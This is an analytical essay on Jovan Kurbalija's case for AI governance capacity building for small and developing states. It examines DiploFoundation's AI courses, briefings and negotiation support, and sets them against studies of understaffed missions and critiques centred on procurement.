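# Jovan Kurbalija on AI capacity building for small and developing states

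## Kurbalija's argument that unequal capacity shuts states out of AI governance

Jovan Kurbalija is a former diplomat who trains other diplomats in the politics of digital technology, with a focus on small and developing countries. He argues that many states have little say in AI governance (the rules, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use AI) because they lack the staff and knowledge to take part. His remedy is capacity building, which means helping a country gain the skills, knowledge and institutions it needs to act for itself. According to RegHorizon's short biography, *Jovan Kurbalija*, he began this work in 1992, when he set up a unit at the Mediterranean Academy of Diplomatic Studies in Malta to deal with information technology and its place in diplomacy.

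That unit grew into DiploFoundation, or Diplo, which the governments of Malta and Switzerland established as an independent non-profit in 2002. In *DiploFoundation & Geneva Internet Platform*, an exhibitor's entry on the website of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, Diplo says its mission is to help small and developing nations "assert their influence in global diplomatic discussions". Since 2014 it has run the Geneva Internet Platform, a Swiss-backed centre for digital policy that Kurbalija heads. The platform hosts Digital Watch, a news and analysis service that reports on Kurbalija's talks and interviews, so a good part of the public record of his views comes from his own organisation.

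This diplomacy runs largely through permanent missions, the embassies that states keep at international organisations such as the UN in Geneva and New York. A mission's diplomats attend meetings, read and amend drafts, sound out other delegations and ask their capital for instructions. Foloppe (2025), in *Diplomacy in the AI Era*, a master's thesis at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, counts a mission there as small if it has five or fewer diplomats. A country's size is a poor guide to the size of its mission. Qatar has eleven diplomats in Geneva, while the much larger Central African Republic has four. A large mission can send people to several meetings at once and relieve them when a negotiation drags on. In a small one, each diplomat covers several subjects without deep knowledge of any, and documents, some only in English, arrive faster than anyone can read them.

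### The steps of the argument

Kurbalija makes most of this argument in CircleID's *2025 Cheat Sheet for Digital and Internet Governance* (2022), an essay that Diplo published first. It covers digital policy as a whole, and one of its ten headings is for AI and data together.

Kurbalija's argument starts from the number of places in which states discuss the rules. On AI alone, he pointed in 2022 to a UNESCO recommendation on ethics, a legal framework in preparation at the Council of Europe, the ITU's work on AI for development, and a group of experts on autonomous weapons. He wrote that initiatives on AI and data were multiplying and that the main challenge was to get some convergence among them. In a later interview, which Diplo's news service summarised in Digital Watch's *Kurbalija: Digital tools are reshaping diplomacy*, he said nearly 50 digital issues were under debate in Geneva. Global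 Partners Digital (2025), a digital rights organisation, likewise describes a rapid spread of UN forums, working groups, treaty processes and committees whose subjects often overlap. Geneva has hosted another forum since then, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which took place in July 2026 and was open to all member states.

Kurbalija holds that digital questions cut across security, trade, human rights and technical standards, so foreign ministries need "boundary spanners", people who can move between those fields. A Geneva mission with five diplomats would struggle to follow all these questions. If they divided 50 digital issues equally, each would have ten, on top of health, migration, human rights and the mission's other work.

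A country can have expertise but lack it where decisions are made. Kurbalija writes that many small and developing countries have built up some expertise in Geneva by following the ITU and other technical organisations, but that their missions in New York typically have none. If negotiations move to New York, he argues, the "policy inclusion gap" between developed and developing countries will widen.

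The essay never quite states the conclusion that a right to attend does not by itself give influence. Kurbalija does write that the more fully countries cover digital issues, the better they will protect their interests abroad, but the argument needs the stronger claim that a state without such coverage gets little from its seat. One reason to think he accepts this is that Cybil Portal, a database of cyber projects, lists him as the contact for *Internet Governance and Digital Policy Capacity Building Programmes*, whose stated aim is the "effective participation" of small and developing countries. The London think tank Chatham House made the point outright in *Digital governance must not marginalize smaller states* (2021), arguing that participation is more than having a seat and that small and medium states need a roadmap to tell them which forums matter to their interests.

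Foloppe's account of negotiations shows how a state's seat can lose its value even though the state keeps its formal rights. Much of the bargaining happens in informal meetings that nobody has a right to attend, and these favour powers with wide networks. Small missions hesitate to stand for leading posts on UN bodies because they could not manage the extra work. They join regional blocs to gain influence, but then defend common positions that are not always their own.

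Kurbalija's idea of inclusion also extends beyond diplomacy. He told the Chinese newspaper Global Times that a third of humanity still had no internet access, but that connectivity alone would not be enough. Digital Watch's *Open-source tech shapes the future of global AI governance* summarises his view that real inclusion also requires skills, market access and a part in decisions, from local communities up to international institutions. Training diplomats cannot provide market access, which matters for the objections to his argument.

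### What small delegations report

The closest independent test of Kurbalija's argument comes from the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. A group of governmental experts has met in Geneva for these talks since 2017. For *Strained missions*, Bhila (2024) interviewed ten diplomats between May and December 2023, each the only person in their mission who dealt with disarmament. Four represented African states, three Asian, two Latin American and one Middle Eastern. Bhila also observed the group's sessions from 2022 onwards, reviewed recordings going back to 2017, and coded the notes and interviews together for recurring themes.

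This study uses "small" loosely. Bhila judges smallness by vulnerability, military and economic weight, and diplomatic resources, and the Asian states had populations of up to 45 million. The findings are therefore relevant to thinly staffed states of the Global South, whatever their population.

Every interviewee raised the size of their delegation. One diplomat recalled that a delegate from a weapons-producing country, assuming every state split the weapons group's report among specialists, asked which paragraph they were in charge of. The diplomat had to read the whole report alone. Another interviewee said their side could not bring even one expert, let alone eight, from the capital, a flight of twelve hours or more. The group's use of consensus makes this worse, because a delegation has to understand a text in technical detail before it can shape it. A small state can take part in the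 UN General Assembly, where states vote, with little effort.

So far this is what we would expect if Kurbalija is right, but Bhila also found obstacles that more staff or training in Geneva would not remove. Most of these states have no national policy on emerging technology, so their diplomats have no position to argue from. They must first become the experts themselves and then convince their capitals that the subject deserves attention. An African diplomat in New York who pressed the issue of gender inequality in disarmament received a stern warning from home for introducing concepts that nobody there had discussed. Another delegate said their country was waiting to see what its partners thought, and Bhila took this to mean China and Russia. Some states stayed quiet about weapons in exchange for support on trade and development, even though their diplomats may have known what they wanted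 to say.

Priorities also affect which forums a state attends. Interviewees said autonomous weapons seemed remote next to "bread and butter" issues such as debt and terrorism. One diplomat gave the example of Barbados, which they considered very strong in climate negotiations but absent from others. A state missing from an AI forum may have sensibly decided to send its one diplomat elsewhere.

Bhila's other main finding is that some of these delegations had influence. In 2020 Costa Rica, Panama and the Philippines began to write joint proposals for a binding treaty. Ten states signed a working paper in 2021, and by early 2024 the group had fifteen members. Most of the debate had been about whether existing humanitarian law covered autonomous weapons, but the group argued that human control over the use of force mattered in itself, on ethical grounds. Bhila says that after the group submitted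 a draft protocol, the big powers began to write their own contributions as draft articles, which are closer to legal text. One interviewee described a Palestinian delegation made up of one woman, and said the United States took her working papers seriously enough to debate them and discuss them in private meetings.

However, the judgement that the group changed the talks comes partly from diplomats who took part in them. Its members include Argentina, Colombia and Nigeria, which do not have small populations, and the process had not produced a treaty when Bhila wrote. Still, the episode is evidence against the idea that a lack of staff shuts a state out altogether. It fits better with the weaker claim that a state with few staff is kept out of most forums but can do well in a few. This is encouraging for capacity building, because the successful delegates knew one subject in depth and had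 allies to share the work with. Training can provide that knowledge, and may also help delegates find allies if it brings the right people together.

Caribbean speakers described similar difficulties at the 2023 Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual open meeting on internet policy. The record is weaker than Bhila's. Digital Watch's *IGF to GDC* is a summary that Diplo's software generated from the session. It carries a warning that it may be inaccurate and in places gets the name of the Global Digital Compact wrong, but it is adequate for the speakers' general points. Rodney Taylor said that shortages of money and staff keep small island developing states from participating fully, even in a forum open to all. Tracy Hackshaw added that climate change, infrastructure and the economy take priority over digital policy. A participant from the Bahamas complained that the relevant government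 departments receive meeting notes only when it is time for the government to decide.

This last complaint matches Bhila's finding about capitals. The problem is often the connection between the mission and the ministry, and training diplomats better improves only the mission's side. Another speaker, Sorina Teleanu, observed that large countries also struggle to keep up with digital policy. If so, the number of forums burdens every state, and the inequality lies in how much of that burden each can manage.

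### Whether diplomacy is the main constraint

Most of this testimony comes from diplomats and others who attend international forums, and they tend to focus on what happens there. But a small state with excellent diplomats in every forum might still buy AI systems it could not test, on terms a foreign company had written.

Cai and Guan (2026) build their case on this point in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai. In their view, inclusive governance rests on "not seats at the table but capability provision". They argue that it is easy to add developing countries to a list of signatories but harder to enable them to evaluate AI models, regulate public procurement, assemble their own datasets and access computing power.

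They base this argument on how unevenly the means of making AI are distributed. By their figures, the United States received $285.9 billion of the $344.7 billion that private investors put into AI in 2025. It hosts over 4,400 data centres, while all of Africa has about 260. Countries with the money and the leading companies can turn those companies' testing methods and compliance tools into standards that everyone else follows in practice. Governments that want access to the European market also have a strong incentive to copy European law, whether or not their diplomats helped shape it. The Pathways Commission, a technology policy commission at Oxford, heard from a participant whose country had to adopt data protection rules as a condition for using an international port.

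Cai and Guan find that developing countries have the most voice in diplomatic bodies such as the General Assembly, whose resolutions on AI are not binding. They have the least where rules have the most practical effect, which for Cai and Guan means technical standards bodies, export control arrangements and bilateral technology deals. On this view, a training programme could fully succeed and still increase these countries' influence mainly in the forums where it matters least. The bodies Cai and Guan list include the ITU, through which, according to Kurbalija, small states built up their expertise in Geneva. The two accounts are compatible if following a standards body's work is different from shaping its output, but Cai and Guan's findings make Kurbalija's example look less hopeful.

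The report comes from a Chinese university and presents China's governance initiatives and open models favourably. But the concentration it describes is not in dispute. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), written after the Global Dialogue, also finds that AI capabilities are concentrated mainly in the United States and China, and argues that this limits other countries' ability to shape standards and governance.

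A second version of the objection concerns decisions made inside governments. *Small States, Big Signals* (2026) reports on the UN Development Programme's (UNDP) work with eleven countries and territories through workshops, stakeholder sessions and visits. Its central finding is that officials make many of the most consequential decisions about AI outside policy frameworks, in procurement offices, in contracts with vendors, when a supplier updates its software, and in everyday uses of AI for which they have no guidance or approval process. A companion UNDP article on Trinidad and Tobago accordingly lists stronger procurement frameworks among the priorities, along with building institutions before AI systems become embedded.

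In GovInsider's *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels*, a former minister of the Maldives goes further, arguing that a state can keep the legal right to govern but lose the material capacity to do so. This happens when critical public functions come to depend on proprietary systems that the state cannot move onto its own machines, and automated surveillance runs faster than a regulator with three staff can follow. Kurbalija's argument about seats also concerns a formal right that a state lacks the means to use, but here the right is the state's authority over its own territory.

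The objection is serious, but UNDP's evidence does not settle how much weight it should have. Workshops in eleven places can show that procurement decisions matter and are unsupervised, but not that these decisions matter more than what states agree in Geneva, because UNDP did not set out to compare the two.

Kurbalija could answer in two ways. The first is that capacity includes more than diplomatic skill. If inclusion takes skills, market access and a part in decisions at every level, then teaching a procurement officer to question a vendor is as much capacity building as teaching a delegate to amend a draft. Digital Watch's machine-written report of a webinar he gave in January 2026 is consistent with this. It lists local AI development among his practical answers to the concentration of AI power, along with Diplo's own AI course.

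The second answer is that international rules limit what a procurement office can do. Kurbalija's 2022 essay discusses the electronic commerce talks among some members of the World Trade Organization, which cover cross-border data flows and laws that require companies to keep data in the country. He notes that Africa and the Caribbean were notably underrepresented. If a government joined an agreement that banned such requirements, its officials might no longer be free to write them into a contract, however skilled they were. Kurbalija also describes Singapore, Australia and Japan as legal powerhouses in this field. Singapore is small but has a great deal of expertise, which supports the view that capacity matters more than size. However, it is also rich and a centre of world trade, so the example doesn't show whether its influence comes from expertise or money.

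The second answer gives diplomats a useful role, even if most of the damage happens in procurement. The first is a bigger problem for Kurbalija. It meets the objection by widening "capacity" to include most of what Cai and Guan ask for, and courses for officials can supply only part of that. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) finds that countries with the political will to govern AI still lack skills, institutions, infrastructure and finance. Training builds skills directly and helps strengthen institutions if the graduates stay in government, but it does not provide infrastructure or finance.

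## Diplo's AI courses for diplomats

Diplo has taught diplomats online for more than twenty years, but it added most of its AI courses in 2024. In 2023, only one of its 16 certificate courses was about AI, according to DiploFoundation's *Annual Report 2023* (2024). DiploFoundation's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists 30 courses, three about AI and a fourth combining AI with cyber diplomacy and internet technology. Most of the evidence on these courses comes from Diplo's own reports and course descriptions, which also serve to attract students and funders.

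### How a course works

Participants study online in groups of up to 30, led by a lecturer or a small team. Each week they read a lecture text and annotate it with comments, questions, arguments and references, and the lecturers and other participants reply alongside the text. Participants also do quizzes, group tasks and simulations, such as a mock negotiation of an international agreement on AI. The week ends with a live discussion on Zoom or by typed chat, which covers questions the annotations left open. Participants can do everything except the live session at any hour, which suits people with full-time jobs in different time zones.

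In 2023 participants and lecturers wrote 20,041 annotations in the 16 certificate courses, or about 1,250 per course, and these received 8,405 replies and comments. DiploFoundation presents this as a "Learning Interactivity Index" of 48%, although 8,405 is 42% of 20,041. These exchanges could matter for influence as well as for learning, because the small delegations in Bhila's study did well when they had allies. A diplomat from Tonga who has spent weeks debating with one from Botswana has met a possible ally, though Diplo's figures don't show whether classmates go on to work together.

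In 2025 Diplo also began shortening its eight-week courses to four weeks, and it says in *From classrooms to workflows* that they will lose no depth. At Diplo's usual five to seven hours a week, this cuts the study time from 40–56 hours to 20–28. Some depth will probably be lost, though only test results from both versions could settle this. But a diplomat who covers ten subjects may have time only for the short version.

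### Courses on AI policy and on using AI

Some of Diplo's AI courses cover what governments should do about AI, and others teach diplomats how to use it in their own work. Kurbalija describes shortages of both knowledge and staff. The policy courses address the shortage of knowledge, and the courses on using AI may ease the shortage of staff by helping existing staff get through more documents.

The main policy course most recently started in February 2026. It lasts six weeks, with one week split between the introduction and the wrap-up. Diplo's *AI Technology, Policy and Governance online course* sets out five weekly modules:

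1. How AI works, from patterns and probabilities to neural networks and large language models.
2. Its effects on jobs, development and human rights, including unequal access to it.
3. Competition between states over AI, and its place in peace and security, including autonomous weapons.
4. What "governance" means, how different accounts of AI's risks shape the global debate, and which layer a rule applies to: computing power, data, algorithms or applications.
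5. Existing approaches, from technical standards and companies' own commitments to national laws and global initiatives, and the organisations behind them.

The last two modules are the most relevant to a small mission. They give a diplomat an overview of the forums and a way to tell what a proposal would regulate, which is close to the roadmap that Chatham House said small and medium states need. The lecturers include Sorina Teleanu, Diplo's director of knowledge. Diplo's *AI Technical Foundations, Policy Dimensions, and Governance Approaches online course*, an earlier description of the same course, quotes several graduates, including Bruno Ané, an adviser at Argentina's mission in Geneva. Ané praises the course's coverage of human rights, health, disarmament, trade and security, a range that a diplomat with several subjects needs.

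The AI in Diplomacy course, which Diplo scheduled for June 2026, is about using AI. Katarina Bojović, Diplo's director of digital diplomacy, teaches it over five weeks. The first of its four modules introduces basic concepts and prompting (writing instructions for an AI model), along with risks such as bias, security breaches and relying on AI too much. The second covers uses such as translation, summaries and consular services. The third is about how far AI can help diplomats prepare for negotiations and support them during the talks. In the fourth, participants practise using AI to condense long documents and write first drafts of reports.

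The fourth module could bring the quickest benefit to a small mission with a backlog of documents. Large missions can use the same tools, so the gap between large and small missions might not close. But a diplomat who can now get through a draft before a meeting is still better off, provided the summary hasn't left out a clause that matters to their country.

### The AI Apprenticeship

Diplo's flagship AI course, the AI Apprenticeship, combines both purposes. Participants learn about AI by building a chatbot that answers questions on a subject they choose from diplomacy, international relations or digital governance. Kurbalija and Bojović teach the course. The first edition ran from October to December 2024 with 40 participants, and Diplo held three more in 2025, including one for international organisations in Geneva.

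Diplo's *AI Apprenticeship online course* describes the autumn 2025 edition, which took eight weeks at four to six hours a week. The course began with a week of orientation, followed by three two-week modules. The first week of each module covered theory and ended with a class meeting. In the second week, participants worked on their assistants and could bring problems to the lecturers in an open session at the end.

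| Weeks | Theory | Practical work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction to the course and to online learning | None yet |
| 2–3 | How AI functions, how to prompt it, and why data matters | Write and refine prompts, assemble a dataset on the chosen topic, make a chatbot |
| 4–5 | Neural networks, the ways in which AI learns, and weights (the numbers a model adjusts in training) | Fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on selected data; review its answers and adjust the prompts |
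| 6–7 | AI agents, advanced prompting, and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) | Analyse the chatbot's output, finish the prompts, make changes that users suggest |
| 8 | None | Submit the final project, complete unfinished tasks, evaluation |

The next edition starts in September 2027 and will be a week longer, with four modules. According to its description, also titled Diplo's *AI Apprenticeship online course*, it will spend more time on the documents a chatbot draws on. Participants will learn to split texts into short passages, or chunks, and have the assistant retrieve the relevant ones before it answers. This is a practical skill for a foreign ministry, which may want an assistant that uses the ministry's own past statements rather than a general model's training data.

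In *How to train diplomats for the AI era?*, Kurbalija argues that building a simple application makes AI easier to grasp. At a 2025 Diplo event summarised in Digital Watch's *Demystifying AI*, he said that setting up a tool such as ChatGPT takes minutes, but fitting AI into an institution's habits and procedures can take a year or more. The speakers concluded that theoretical sessions on AI ethics were not enough and that staff needed hands-on experience.

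Kurbalija uses national flags to explain language models to non-technical people. An AI system can group flags by shared colours and symbols and predict what a new one will look like. It would predict a Nordic cross for Greenland, based on the flags of its neighbours, but Greenland chose a different design. He uses the example to show that a system that relies on patterns may handle the usual case well and miss the exception. This is a useful warning for diplomats because their country's position may be the exception.

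Diplo links the method to Switzerland's apprenticeship tradition, which it describes as learning by doing, with guidance from a mentor and critical thinking. OECD's *Vocational education and training in Switzerland* reports that about two-thirds of young Swiss people enter vocational training. Many split their time between a vocational school and a host company, and the rest attend a vocational school full-time. Diplo's course borrows the mentoring and the alternation of theory and practice, but its apprentices have no host company and study part-time online for 32 to 48 hours. The course is most like a Swiss apprenticeship when the final project meets a need at the participant's workplace, because the participant then has a real task and colleagues who can judge the result.

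*Switzerland's Apprenticeship Playbook for the AI Era*, a summary by the Swiss trade promotion agency Switzerland Global Enterprise, says the model can help close gaps in AI skills and strengthen people's instincts for governance. The claim about skills is plausible. Someone whose chatbot has invented a treaty article will probably check the next AI summary, and will have better questions for a company selling their ministry an AI system. One graduate, Michal Natorski of Maastricht University, said the course enables people to "ask the right questions to the right people about AI". Such questions would help with the procurement decisions that UNDP found so important, and the course is open to government officials as well as diplomats.

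The second part needs more support, because a small chatbot teaches little about the issues that make AI governance contentious, such as who controls computing power or how to test the most capable models for dangerous behaviour. A delegate who wants to work on these issues would still need the policy course.

The Apprenticeship is also not mainly for small states. The five graduates Diplo quotes work for the Swiss foreign ministry, the World Health Organization in Switzerland, a Dutch university, a Serbian research institute and the commission of the West African bloc ECOWAS. These testimonials were picked for publicity and are not a representative sample, but they are consistent with the edition for Geneva organisations. Diplo also reports that in 2025 it taught EU staff in Geneva to use AI in their daily work and helped Poland's diplomatic academy adopt AI. Demand for this training evidently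 extends well beyond the countries in Diplo's mission statement.

### How many people the courses reach

In 2025 Diplo ran 26 online courses for 640 people. It reports that 92% finished and 64% came from developing and least developed countries. About 410 people therefore came from these countries, or 16 per course, across all of Diplo's subjects. The number who studied AI must be much smaller. If each of the three Apprenticeship editions that year had drawn 40 participants, as the first edition did, the total would have been 120, counting participants from both rich and poor countries.

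The share from developing and least developed countries had been higher the year before, at 75%, according to Digital Watch's *Diplo Academy redefines diplomatic training with AI*. In 2023 it was 72%, or 380 people out of 528. Diplo gives no reason for the fall in 2025. But slightly more people from these countries enrolled in 2025 than in 2023, because total enrolment had grown.

These percentages are a poor measure of small states' participation, because "developing" covers countries of every size. Mexico's foreign ministry has enrolled its diplomats in Diplo's courses since 2004, and 72 of them took part in 2024. A Malta-funded scholarship fund specifically for small states supported fewer people, 62 from 16 countries. Diplo's reports are ambiguous about the year, but it was most likely also 2024.

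The year of the 62 scholarships is uncertain because DiploFoundation dates them inconsistently. The 2024 report says that Malta provided the money in 2022 and that the participants studied throughout 2023, but the caption of the accompanying map gives 2024. The previous year's report has almost the same wording about 2022 and 2023, but with 26 participants from six countries. The two figures can't both be right for 2023, so someone probably updated the numbers for the 2024 report and left the old dates in place.

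If so, the fund grew from six countries in 2023 to 16 in 2024. All six from 2023 (Guyana, Jamaica, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Tonga, and Trinidad and Tobago) were included again in 2024. The new ones included Belize, Grenada, Maldives and Mauritius, as well as Madagascar and Sudan, which each have tens of millions of people. A second Maltese fund gave full or partial support to 112 people from 43 developing countries, up from 50 people from 27 countries.

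The small-states fund supported about four people per country. Four newly trained people would make a large difference in a mission of five diplomats, but they may work in different ministries at home. They could also have taken any of Diplo's courses, from humanitarian diplomacy to digital commerce, so a country might get one person a year trained in AI, or none. One trained person could still help a lot if they follow AI policy for several years.

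### Fees and funding

The Apprenticeship costs €990, the AI governance course €550 and AI in Diplomacy €500. Diplo offers a limited number of partial scholarships to diplomats and other international relations professionals from developing countries, who must submit a CV and a statement of what they and their country would gain. It also gives discounts to its alumni and to institutions that enrol several people, and encourages applicants to look for other funding. Applicants need postgraduate-level English and a regular internet connection. Diplo can cancel a course that attracts fewer than 15 applications.

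Diplo's income was €3,146,703 in 2024, up from €2,864,734 in 2023. The accounts don't show whether the courses are a cheap way to build capacity, because they don't split this income between the courses and Diplo's other activities. These include the Geneva Internet Platform, the Digital Watch news service, an EU-funded project for civil society groups and research. An average cost per learner would also combine people taking a four-week course with people taking a master's degree that Diplo runs with the University of Malta.

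### Whether the courses give countries more influence

Diplo has kept its completion rate at 92% for three years, which is high for part-time study by busy people. This suggests that participants find the courses worth their time, but many have paid a fee, been sent by an employer or argued for a scholarship, so they probably start out more committed than most online students.

The alumni figure is also hard to interpret. Diplo counted over 7,850 alumni at the end of 2024 and over 8,200 a year later, an increase of about 350, although about 590 people completed a course during that year. Some of them may have already taken another course, which would explain part of the difference. The total includes everyone who has joined the network, whatever they studied and wherever they work now.

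Diplo has mostly used stories to show how its courses affect countries. *Strengthening Voices of Small and Developing Countries 10 Years of Diplomatic Training*, a booklet DiploFoundation published with support from the Commonwealth Secretariat, uses participants' accounts to illustrate what the training did for them and their countries. Such accounts can show how a course might help, but an organisation has little reason to publish accounts from people its course didn't help. No outside evaluation of Diplo's courses has been found.

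Other organisations that train diplomats have somewhat better evidence. The UN Institute for Training and Research (UNITAR) *Results Report 2025* counts 371,703 learners that year, of whom 78%, or about 290,000, came from developing countries, compared with Diplo's 410. Most UNITAR learners were not diplomats, and a climate change platform alone drew nearly 200,000 new learners. A fairer comparison is with UNITAR's diplomatic training at UN headquarters in New York, which reached over 8,000 diplomats and other delegates through 93 events.

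UNITAR also surveys people some time after their training, and 77% of those who replied in 2025 said they had applied what they learned. This measure is more informative than a completion rate, though it depends on people's own judgement and on who chose to reply. People can also apply a skill at work without changing what states agree to.

The two organisations also teach differently. UNITAR has an online AI course for decision-makers that people take at their own pace over three months. Such a course can admit another thousand learners at little extra cost, while Diplo would need more lecturers and groups. But Diplo can offer feedback from a tutor and weeks of discussion with officials from other countries. If those don't help people learn more or make useful contacts, the self-paced model is the better use of money.

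Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, takes an approach between these two. In December 2025 it gave a four-day online course on AI diplomacy to officials from the member states of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc. Clingendael's *ASEAN officials and diplomats deepen regional cooperation on AI diplomacy* (2026) describes sessions on civil and military AI governance, disinformation and the use of AI in diplomatic work. Participants also worked in groups to analyse the risks AI posed to their own institutions. Four days is short, but the officials' governments already negotiate together, so they may find it easier to turn a shared course into a shared position than people from sixteen scattered states would. Clingendael reports no results for the course.

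Clingendael reports that 80% of the alumni of its training in peace negotiations took part in a negotiation within a year, and that 89% of those believed the techniques had improved the result. These are the alumni's own opinions, and many may have signed up because they were about to negotiate. Still, Diplo could ask everyone who has taken an AI course the same two questions.

An outside evaluator could go further and try to survey nearly all the alumni of Diplo's AI courses, since the courses are small enough. Iceland's GRÓ centre, which runs four postgraduate training programmes, had an external evaluation of its work from 2018 to 2023. According to GRÓ, more than 92% of its 471 fellows from those years answered the alumni survey. With so few missing, the results can't reflect only the most satisfied fellows.

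An evaluator would have to follow graduates after the courses to find out whether the training increases their country's influence. Tests before and after a course would measure what they had learned. A year or two later, the evaluator could check whether graduates still worked on AI, and whether their missions had begun to attend more meetings on it, propose wording or stand for leading posts. The evaluator could also check the drafts of an agreement to see whether any of the proposed wording was kept. For each of these measures, the evaluator would need to compare graduates with similar people who missed the course, such as applicants who narrowly failed to get a scholarship.

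About four scholarship holders per country would be too few for firm statistics, so much of the evidence would have to come from interviews and a close reading of the drafts, as in Bhila's study. The interviews should include officials in the capital, because their instructions limit what even a well-trained delegate can do.

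## Support for diplomats while UN negotiations are under way

Courses give diplomats general knowledge, often months or years before they need it. During a negotiation, diplomats also need to know what is in the latest draft, which states object to which paragraph, and when their capital has to send instructions. This information goes out of date within weeks, so nobody can teach it in advance. Diplo has tried to supply it since the Geneva Internet Platform opened. The platform's *Briefing for Geneva Permanent Missions* (2014) describes an early "just-in-time course" that followed internet policy negotiations as they developed, including the run-up to a global meeting in São Paulo two months later.

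### The Tech Attachés Circle

The Tech Attachés Circle is an informal network of diplomats who cover digital policy at missions in Geneva. Diplo runs it through the Geneva Internet Platform, with a focus on small and developing states. At its invitation-only briefings, Diplo's experts go through recent negotiations and documents, and the diplomats ask questions. Digital Watch's profile of the organisation, *DiploFoundation*, describes the briefings as monthly, but Diplo itself lists eight for 2024. Diplo and the platform announced at least three more in 2025 and one in March 2026.

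| Date | Subject of the briefing |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | Predictions for AI and digital policy |
| February 2024 | Interim report of the AI Advisory Body, an expert group set up by the UN Secretary-General |
| April 2024 | First draft of the Global Digital Compact |
| May 2024 | The Compact, AI governance, and the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN process on digital development |
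| July 2024 | AI tools and the Compact |
| September 2024 | The Compact and the UN convention on cybercrime |
| October 2024 | Next steps on the Compact and its relevance for Geneva |
| December 2024 | Preparations for the twenty-year review of WSIS |
| April 2025 | The WSIS review, and the draft resolution on two new UN bodies for AI |
| May 2025 | UN reform, AI and digital governance |
| December 2025 | Results of the WSIS review |
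| March 2026 | Which Geneva organisations work on AI governance, and what comes next |

Five briefings in 2024 covered the Compact from its first draft until after its adoption. A diplomat who attended all five could keep up with the agreement without studying every version of the text.

The April 2025 session is the clearest example of help during a negotiation on AI. A month earlier, states had received the first draft of a resolution to set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel on AI. Diplo's *Tech attache briefing* (2025) announced a review of the draft's provisions while talks continued in New York, so a mission that disliked a paragraph could still ask its government to seek a change. For the March 2026 session, less than four months before the first Global Dialogue, Diplo's *Tech attache briefing* (2026) instead announced that Sorina Teleanu would map the Geneva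 organisations that deal with AI and look ahead to coming meetings.

The Circle meets in Geneva, but states negotiated both the Compact and the AI resolution in New York, so a Geneva diplomat who learns something useful has to persuade officials in their capital, or a colleague in New York, to act on it. Diplo has also trained New York diplomats directly. It reports holding two-day sessions in June 2023, for 48 people from 38 countries, and in December 2023, for 38 diplomats from 33 countries. Both took place before states had a draft of the Compact, so they were more like short courses than support during negotiations.

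It is also hard to tell how many small missions the Circle reaches, because DiploFoundation's annual reports list its topics but not its attendance. For a separate dialogue for Geneva diplomats in March 2024, Diplo reserved half of up to 40 seats for least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island developing states (*Global digital governance*, 2024). This stops large missions from taking every seat, but it doesn't help a mission that can't spare anyone. When Foloppe asked small Geneva missions for interviews, only about a fifth agreed. Several of the others said they were too busy, and briefings compete for the same staff time.

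### Policy Meets Tech

Diplo also ran Policy Meets Tech, a series on how digital technologies work, for diplomats at the Geneva missions of small and developing countries. The US mission in Geneva supported it. After a launch event in September 2023, the series held six technical sessions. Only the November 2023 session was about AI. The others covered internet technology in October 2023 and cryptography, virtual reality and the metaverse, quantum computing, and satellites in 2024.

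Technical experts and Diplo's policy staff explained what each technology could and could not do, then discussed its standards, governance and relevance to foreign policy. The cryptography session took three hours, according to Diplo's *Policy Meets Tech #3* (2024). Such background is useful in a negotiation because a delegate who understands encryption can ask whether a proposal to let police read private messages would also make those messages easier for criminals to read. But the series resembled a course in that it did not follow any particular draft.

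DiploFoundation says participants rated the sessions highly and wanted more of them, though it gives no scores. The project nevertheless ended in June 2024. Missions can still get similar sessions through the ITU's *Demystifying Digital series*, in which a mission requests a session, chooses the topic and hosts the event. This gives the mission more control over what it learns, but also more to organise.

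### The West African and African Union programme

Diplo's fullest attempt to combine training with help during a negotiation was for the UN's Open-Ended Working Group, where states discussed cybersecurity. In 2023, Diplo, the German development agency GIZ and the ECOWAS commission trained and certified a first group of "cyber diplomats" from West African foreign ministries. They extended the programme to the African Union in 2024.

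It began with a workshop in Addis Ababa on 15–16 April 2024. Thirty diplomats from the African Union's member states and its commission studied the UN process alongside regional agreements such as the Malabo Convention, the African Union's treaty on cybersecurity and personal data.

An online course in English and French followed from 9 May to 13 June. Participants discussed texts in a virtual classroom and met by video each week, with both human and AI translation. Twenty-two diplomats from ten West African countries and the ECOWAS commission met in Accra on 5–7 June to simulate the working group's negotiations. Customised chatbots and translation tools were available to help them. A delegate who concedes a point too early in a simulation can learn from the mistake without binding their government.

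Diplo also produced a toolkit for participants to use with their colleagues. It included a presentation with regional case studies, a glossary, and a fact sheet on the main issues and negotiations. The toolkit was a sensible addition because Bhila found that many governments had no policy for their diplomats to argue from. Delegates are more likely to get instructions if they have convinced colleagues at home that the subject is important.

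The last stage took place during the actual negotiations, after diplomats had asked for more targeted support as the working group entered its final phase. In November and December, Diplo briefed diplomats from African Union member states in New York online, then held an in-person session there during the week of the December meeting, so delegates could use what they heard within days. The session covered the negotiation's dynamics, where states agreed and disagreed, and wider developments, including the Compact.

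The programme reached diplomats in Addis Ababa, foreign ministries in West Africa and missions in New York. If they stay in touch, a delegate in New York who urgently needs instructions may find someone in the ministry who understands the request. DiploFoundation reports a growing network and "significant interest" in adding cyber issues to foreign policy agendas. It doesn't say how many people attended in New York, whether anyone from Accra contributed to the December talks, or whether African delegations proposed any wording as a result.

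Much of the method would work for AI negotiations, where delegates also have to read drafts, find allies and agree regional positions. In a small mission, the same person may well cover both AI and cybersecurity. The New York session had already gone beyond cybersecurity to discuss the Compact, which called for the new AI panel and Global Dialogue.

Teaching material on AI would need more work. The Malabo Convention gave participants a regional starting point on cybersecurity, but the African Union did not write it for AI. Timing would also be harder because states discuss AI in many forums at once. Diplo could plan each step around the working group, which was a single set of talks nearing its end.

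Some of those forums don't negotiate a text. The UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes the Dialogue as a place to discuss cooperation and share best practices, and the co-chairs draw on the discussions to write a summary. A delegate to such a meeting needs help writing a short statement with a point the co-chairs will want to include. The Accra method would have better suited the 2025 resolution that set up the Dialogue, because states negotiated that text line by line.

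### AI-assisted reports of meetings

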